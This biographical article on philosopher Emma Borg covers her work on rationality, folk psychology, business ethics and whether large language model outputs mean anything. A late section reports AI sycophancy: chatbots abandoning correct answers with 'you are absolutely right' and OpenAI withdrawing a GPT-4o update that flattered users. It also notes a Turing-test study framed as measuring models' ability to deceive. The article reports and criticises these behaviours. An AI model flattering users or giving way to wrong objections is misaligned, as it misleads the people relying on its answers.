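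Borg gives a different answer to the argument that people try to reason and fail. In a task Peter Wason devised, participants see four cards, including ones showing E, 2 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The correct choices are E and 7, since only those cards could break the rule, but only about 10% of people choose them. Many turn over the 2. Borg replies that finding a vowel behind the 2 could make the rule more likely to be true, even though the card cannot disprove it. People also do far better on the task when the rule is about who is old enough to drink alcohol.

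Borg even defends some motivated reasoning, in which people let their existing beliefs guide their search for evidence. A buyer who has settled on a Honda and skips the Toyota advertisements is saving effort for other decisions. Borg accepts that this can turn into a refusal to face facts, and says only work on particular cases can show when it does. Without a general test, her relaxed standard could excuse too much. She also allows exceptions, such as members of doomsday cults who become more convinced after the world fails to end. A few such cases do not refute her claim, which is about what people typically do, but they do count against the stronger claim that people always adjust their beliefs to the evidence.

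### Understanding other people

Common-sense psychology also includes a view about how people understand each other, which smart behaviour-reading threatens. In *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, Borg (2018) describes a trend among philosophers and animal researchers towards treating behaviour-reading as the normal way of understanding others. Chimpanzees, for example, beg only from people who can see them. Daniel Povinelli and others argue that a chimpanzee could do this without knowing anything about seeing, by checking for a clear line between itself and a person's open eyes. If humans usually understand each other in the same way, beliefs and desires play little part in everyday social life.

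Borg accepts that behaviour-reading has a role, but she does not think it can replace appeals to beliefs and desires. She gave Mölder an example from Fodor. A stranger phones to invite her to give a lecture, and she says she will be on the 3 p.m. flight next Thursday. Both of them then turn up at the airport. If one of them is missing, the reason is probably a problem with the airline or the traffic.

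People make and keep an endless variety of arrangements, many of them new. A behaviour-reader could say that people who announce a flight usually take it, but it is hard to believe that anyone has learned a separate regularity for each kind of arrangement. Knowing what someone wants and believes lets an observer predict what they will do in situations that neither has met before. This is a good argument that people sometimes need to think about beliefs and desires, but it is weaker evidence that they usually do, because much of daily life is as predictable as Jill's behaviour at the tap.

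### Habits, skills and fidgets

Friedman (2025) reviewed the book for *The Review of Metaphysics*. In the same year the philosopher Peter Carruthers published *Explaining our Actions*, a critique of common-sense theorising in general. In *Mental actions*, a post about his own book, Carruthers emphasises that many kinds of action fall outside the standard model of belief and desire, including skilled actions and those caused directly by feelings. A pianist, for example, may play correctly without having a belief about each note. A companion post, *Which actions?*, treats such actions as just as much the person's own. This objection does not depend on showing that anyone is irrational.

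Borg took up objections of this kind in a talk in April 2026. In the abstract (University of York, *Twitches, Fidgets, Habits, Skills*, 2026), she grants that if fidgets, habits and skills all lie outside common-sense psychology, it explains only "a tiny sliver of human action". She replies that the objection assumes two isolated systems, one for thought and one for action, and that there is reason to reject this assumption. This reply is promising for skills and many habits, since a pianist can say why they are playing a piece and can stop if the fire alarm rings. It is harder to see what reason someone has for drumming their fingers. Borg could exclude fidgets without losing much, but she cannot exclude habits, because they fill so much of an ordinary day.

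### Business ethics

Much of Borg's business ethics starts from the financial crisis of 2007 to 2008. The philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin blamed the crisis largely on bankers' failures to seek and use knowledge properly, and recommended improving those habits instead of trying to make banking more ethical. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Borg finds this suggestion interesting but has reservations. In a 2020 article she turned to "doux commerce", the old idea that trade civilises people by teaching them honesty, tolerance and fair dealing. The crisis challenges this idea because so many large firms behaved badly at once. The article also discusses the social licence to operate, which means that a company needs society's continuing acceptance as well as legal permission to trade. Borg has also argued that governments should take a unified approach to overseeing firms that accepted state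 aid during the Covid-19 pandemic, instead of attaching separate conditions to each fund. The University of Reading's *Philosophy Research Division* page credits her with showing that good conduct brings firms an "ethical dividend", since fair treatment helps them keep staff and the knowledge those staff have built up. She and Ethical Reading, a local non-profit organisation, launched a code of ethics for businesses in June 2019. The dividend may persuade a reluctant manager, but it gives a firm no reason to behave well when doing so costs more than it brings in, whereas a social licence does if society is willing to withdraw it.

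## Writing on meaning and large language models

### Grindrod and the question at Reading

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and philosophers soon began to argue about whether its fluent sentences meant anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière recall in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that very little philosophy on large language models had been published when they posted the paper in April 2023.

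The earliest firm date for Borg's work on LLMs is 6 November 2024, when she told Mölder that she had written about them. She may have begun in 2023, while she was still at Reading, but no dated talk or draft confirms this. Her paper "LLMs, Turing tests and Chinese rooms" came out in the journal *Inquiry* in 2025.

In November 2023, Borg's colleague Jumbly Grindrod, a philosophy lecturer at the University of Reading, wrote the university's World Philosophy Day post *Can language models like ChatGPT use words meaningfully*. Grindrod complained that popular discussion conflated five questions: whether ChatGPT is conscious, whether it is a general intelligence, whether it can believe or intend anything, whether it understands what it writes, and whether it can use words meaningfully. Grindrod largely assumed that the answer to the first four was no, but treated the fifth as separate.

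Grindrod was also working with Nat Hansen, who had directed the Centre for Cognition Research with Borg, and J.D. Porter of Stanford. They were interested in distributional semantics, the approach from which LLMs developed, which treats a word's meaning as the pattern of its appearances across a large body of text. In the simplest version, as Grindrod explains, a computer counts how often "dog" appears next to every other word. For example, "dog" might appear next to "barked" 40 times and next to "purred" once, with the figures reversed for "cat". Each word gets a long list of these counts, and words with similar lists have similar meanings.

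Philosophers have long objected that if each word's meaning depends on its relations to all the others, a change to one word should change the meaning of them all. But "kettle" kept its meaning when English gained "Brexit". The three researchers replied that what matters is how words differ from one another, and that the particular numbers are only one way of recording these differences. They also built their own language models and found that the words' positions stayed very stable as they added text. They thought the changes they did see reflected real shifts in meaning.

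This is quite different from Borg's theory, in which a word stands for something in the world. The dictionary entries in her theory include information about which words go together, and counts like these could supply some of it. But it is not obvious how any number of neighbouring words could determine which animals "dog" applies to.

### Turing's test and Searle's room

Two thought experiments dominate the debate that Borg joined. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and must work out which is which. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell them apart.

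The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known reply in 1980. In the version in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), someone who cannot read Chinese works alone in a room with a book of instructions for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules and passes back fluent answers without understanding any of it. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rule is not enough for meaning. In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared the predicament to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols, so the learner eventually needs a connection to something outside language, such as seeing and handling things.

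Borg describes a stand-off between Turing's view that a system that behaves well enough deserves to be treated as having intentions and meaning, and Searle's view that no behaviour could be good enough. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, she thinks debates about LLMs have in many ways struggled to get past this opposition. In her *Inquiry* paper, she asks whether examining the features that sceptics think give words their meaning would help.

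This approach is sensible because the claim that "something is missing" is hard to argue with until a sceptic says what. If the missing thing is contact with objects, for example, one can ask how much contact people have with the things they talk about. Most people who use the word "neutrino" have never detected one. If it is intentions, one can ask which intentions a sentence requires and why. A later version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* lists Borg's *Inquiry* paper, along with work by Grindrod, among recent discussions of meaning and reference in systems that learn from text.

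### "Use them, enjoy them"

Borg gave her own view most directly in the interview with Mölder, where she said that, for now, people should certainly think of an LLM's outputs as meaningful because they are "well-constructed outputs in a recognised, meaningful natural language". She added that LLMs take account of syntax and context and produce appropriate sentences.

Suppose a chatbot writes to a tourist, "The British Museum is closed on Mondays." This is false, but on Borg's view the sentence still means what it would mean in a guidebook. The tourist knows what would make it true, and can check the opening hours to find out that the museum opens on Mondays.

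She finds it much harder to treat the chatbot as a partner in conversation. To talk with someone, she says, she has to assume that they are mostly trying to tell her the truth. She does not think anyone can assume this about an LLM, because "its operating aim is not to convey truth but to convince". It produces what is predictable and likely, which is often true but need not be. She expects programmers to find this problem very hard to solve, because truth is difficult to turn into something they can measure. She recommends using and enjoying the systems without trusting them, and checking anything important. The HMRC committee she advises later doubted that the public would do this checking.

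Her description of what LLMs aim at is a little too simple, because predicting the next word is only the first stage of training. Developers then reward some answers over others, and in mathematics or programming they can reward the correct ones. Where they can't check answers automatically, they often rely on people's ratings, and people may prefer a confident falsehood to an honest "I don't know". Borg's worry therefore applies more to questions like the tourist's than to mathematical ones.

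Borg did not mention minimal semantics in this part of the interview, but her answer fits it well. If a sentence gets its literal content from its words and grammar, and a hearer can recover that content without knowing what the speaker intends, then the tourist can understand the chatbot without deciding whether it intends anything. This fit does not prove her answer correct, because minimal semantics is a claim about what hearers need to know. A sentence might still need somebody's intention behind it to have a meaning, even if hearers never need to know what that intention was.

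Her work on linguistic liability also leaves open who is responsible when a chatbot tells a tourist the wrong opening days for a museum. If the museum's own website made the mistake, the tourist could complain to the museum. The chatbot's false sentence has a definite literal content, but nobody obviously vouched for it. The company that runs the chatbot might be responsible, but it did not choose the sentence and may never see it.

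### Whether meaning needs intentions

The most direct challenge to Borg's position comes from Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They presented an earlier version at a conference of the Institute of Philosophy in London, where Borg works. Their argument has two premises:

1. The outputs of an LLM have literal meanings only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them.
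2. LLMs cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kinds.

If both are true, the sentence about the British Museum means nothing when a chatbot produces it, although the same words would mean something in a letter from a friend. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that their conclusion sounds implausible at first, and that LLMs are fluent and useful.

The first premise is strongest where the words alone don't settle what is meant. "The bank is closed" could be about a lender or a riverbank. What a person had in mind when writing it seems to settle which, but if an LLM has nothing in mind, it is unclear what could. Demonstratives raise the same problem. Borg allows that a speaker's intention may fix which bottle "that bottle" refers to, and claims only that the hearer need not know the intention. So if a chatbot without intentions writes "that bottle", the phrase may not refer to any bottle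 on her account.

Borg could answer that the conversation settles such cases, so that "bank" means a lender if the user has been asking about mortgages. People do read chatbots this way in practice, but this answer gives context a larger role than her theory officially allows, which was Gasparri's objection to her treatment of ambiguous words. The difficulty also doesn't affect every sentence equally. Very little in "The British Museum is closed on Mondays" can be read in more than one way, so an intention is less necessary to settle its meaning.

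Grindrod rejects the first premise more systematically, largely granting that LLMs have no beliefs or intentions but arguing that this is the wrong test. Theories of how words come to be about things are separate from theories of how thoughts do, because a speaker can rely on a language that already exists. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still ask whether the tree in the garden is an elm, and the word still means elm. Grindrod argues that two theories about words allow an LLM's words to have meaning. On Gareth Evans's account of names, some people know the thing named and keep the practice going, while others simply pick up the name and use it. On Ruth Millikan's theory, a word means what it does because of the function that has kept it in use.

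Borg has also written on Millikan. An abstract on PhilPeople calls Millikan's work on content "compelling" and describes a paper on its consequences for the philosophy of language. The abstract does not mention LLMs, so it is not evidence that Borg shares Grindrod's argument. She argues more simply that the sentences LLMs produce are meaningful because they are well formed and belong to a language that already has meaning.

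Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the reply that a machine might borrow meanings by deferring to other speakers. They have a good case. The person who asks about the elm wants to use the word as other people do, which is itself an intention. If waves happened to leave marks on a beach in the shape of an English sentence, many people would say that the marks meant nothing.

But an LLM is not much like the waves. It produces "closed on Mondays" because millions of people have used those words to say when places are shut, and it would have produced something else if they had used them differently. Borg's remark about syntax and context is relevant because waves are sensitive to neither. The real disagreement is whether this kind of dependence is enough for meaning, or whether someone has to intend to follow the practice. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a chatbot does not mean anything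 by its sentences, their conclusion is well supported. The claim that the sentences themselves have no meaning is stronger, and Borg and Grindrod's view that they do have meaning is more natural, at least for sentences without words like "that".

The second premise also depends partly on how developers build the systems. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* gives as one reason for it that LLMs learn from text alone and so have no information about the things words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that LLMs have since become more multimodal, handling images or sound as well as text, and that developers more often connect them to tools. A model that has processed photographs of the museum has some link to it besides words, but it does not follow that the model intends anything.

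### Three remarks from 2024

In the same interview, Borg said that LLMs "absolutely pass Turing tests". At the time, this went further than the formal evidence. The first convincing result came a few months later, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each participant spent five minutes exchanging messages with a person and an AI system at once, then said which was the person. When the researchers told the models to play a humanlike character, participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

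GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT when Borg spoke, did much worse. Without instructions to play a character, it passed for human 21% of the time, compared with 23% for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. So Borg was right about what LLMs could do, but the ordinary chatbot of 2024 may have been less convincing than she suggested. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of a model's ability to deceive people. Their result therefore supports her advice about trust better than it supports any view about meaning, since Searle's person in the room could also pass.

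Borg also said that LLMs give in easily, very often replying "you are absolutely right" when a user says their answer is wrong. She therefore doubted that they could write good philosophy books, which need to be consistent from start to finish. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered and agreed with users too readily. The episode supports her description of the chatbots of the time. But if developers can make the tendency worse with one update, they can also reduce it, so her doubt about books is the remark most likely to become outdated.

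Whether a chatbot is right to give way depends on whether the objection was good. Earlier in the interview, Borg praised philosophers for changing their minds when the facts change. She thinks adult humans typically respond to reasons, but a chatbot that drops a correct answer as quickly as a wrong one does not. Researchers can test for this by challenging both right and wrong answers and counting how often the chatbot abandons each.

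Her third claim was that LLMs are black boxes. We know that they predict the next word, she said, but not what their internal states represent. This is still largely true, though less so than when she said it. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that their model Claude, when writing a rhyming couplet, selected possible rhymes before it began the second line, and that they could change the line by altering the internal states involved. Such findings reveal parts of the process but do not settle whether LLMs have humanlike abilities or only match patterns, because that dispute, according to the abstract of *The Philosophy of Language Models*, comes from "deep‐seated philosophical disagreements" about language and the mind. Borg did not know whether philosophers or computer scientists would eventually explain the systems, and thought they might have to do it together.

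### *Meaning: A Very Short Introduction*

The *Inquiry* paper was for specialists, but Borg also wrote a book for readers with no background in philosophy, with Sarah Fisher, now a lecturer at Cardiff University. According to the New Books Network's *Emma Borg and Sarah A. Fisher, "Meaning"*, they consider three possible sources of a word's meaning: things in the world, things in the mind, and social practices. The first idea suits "Donald Trump", which seems to mean the man, but not "Santa Claus", which has nobody to stand for. The same puzzle about "Pegasus" attracted Borg to the subject as a student. Ideas in the mind can give such names a meaning, but then it is harder to explain how language connects with anything outside the speaker. The third approach, which Borg and Fisher discuss mainly through Ludwig Wittgenstein, focuses on what people do with words.

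The book's practical topics include lying and misleading, slurs, propaganda, and disputes over words in the law. None of its seven chapters is about AI, but the three approaches help to explain why philosophers disagree about chatbots. Someone who thinks words get their meaning from things will ask how an LLM is connected to those things. Someone who looks to the mind will ask, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye do, whether it has the right thoughts and intentions. The third approach is the most favourable to LLMs, since they learn from an enormous record of how people use words. A critic could still say they have only the record and take no part in the life in which people use those words.

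Borg and Fisher do not tell readers which approach to prefer, and mention only briefly that each may be partly right, which could frustrate beginners. Oxford University Press quotes favourable reviews on its page for *Meaning*, as one would expect from a publisher. The philosopher John Collins recommended the book "unreservedly" in *Society*, and L. A. Wilkinson in *Choice* found it very readable for such an abstract subject.

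### Other questions about AI

Borg told Mölder that LLMs raise moral questions as well as questions about meaning. She asked whether people should treat them as agents and whether they might deserve moral consideration. She did not answer these questions, but expected such questions to become more pressing. She also predicted that work on consent and trust would become important, partly because AI is changing how people deal with one another.

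Borg also had a practical concern that funding bodies may prefer an LLM to a research assistant because it is cheaper. An assistant draws on everything they have read and everyone they have talked to, and Borg doubts that a computer would provide the same unpredictability.

Borg makes no statement in the interview or on her website about catastrophic risks from AI, alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), or how governments should regulate AI. The closest she has come to AI policy is her work on the HMRC committee.
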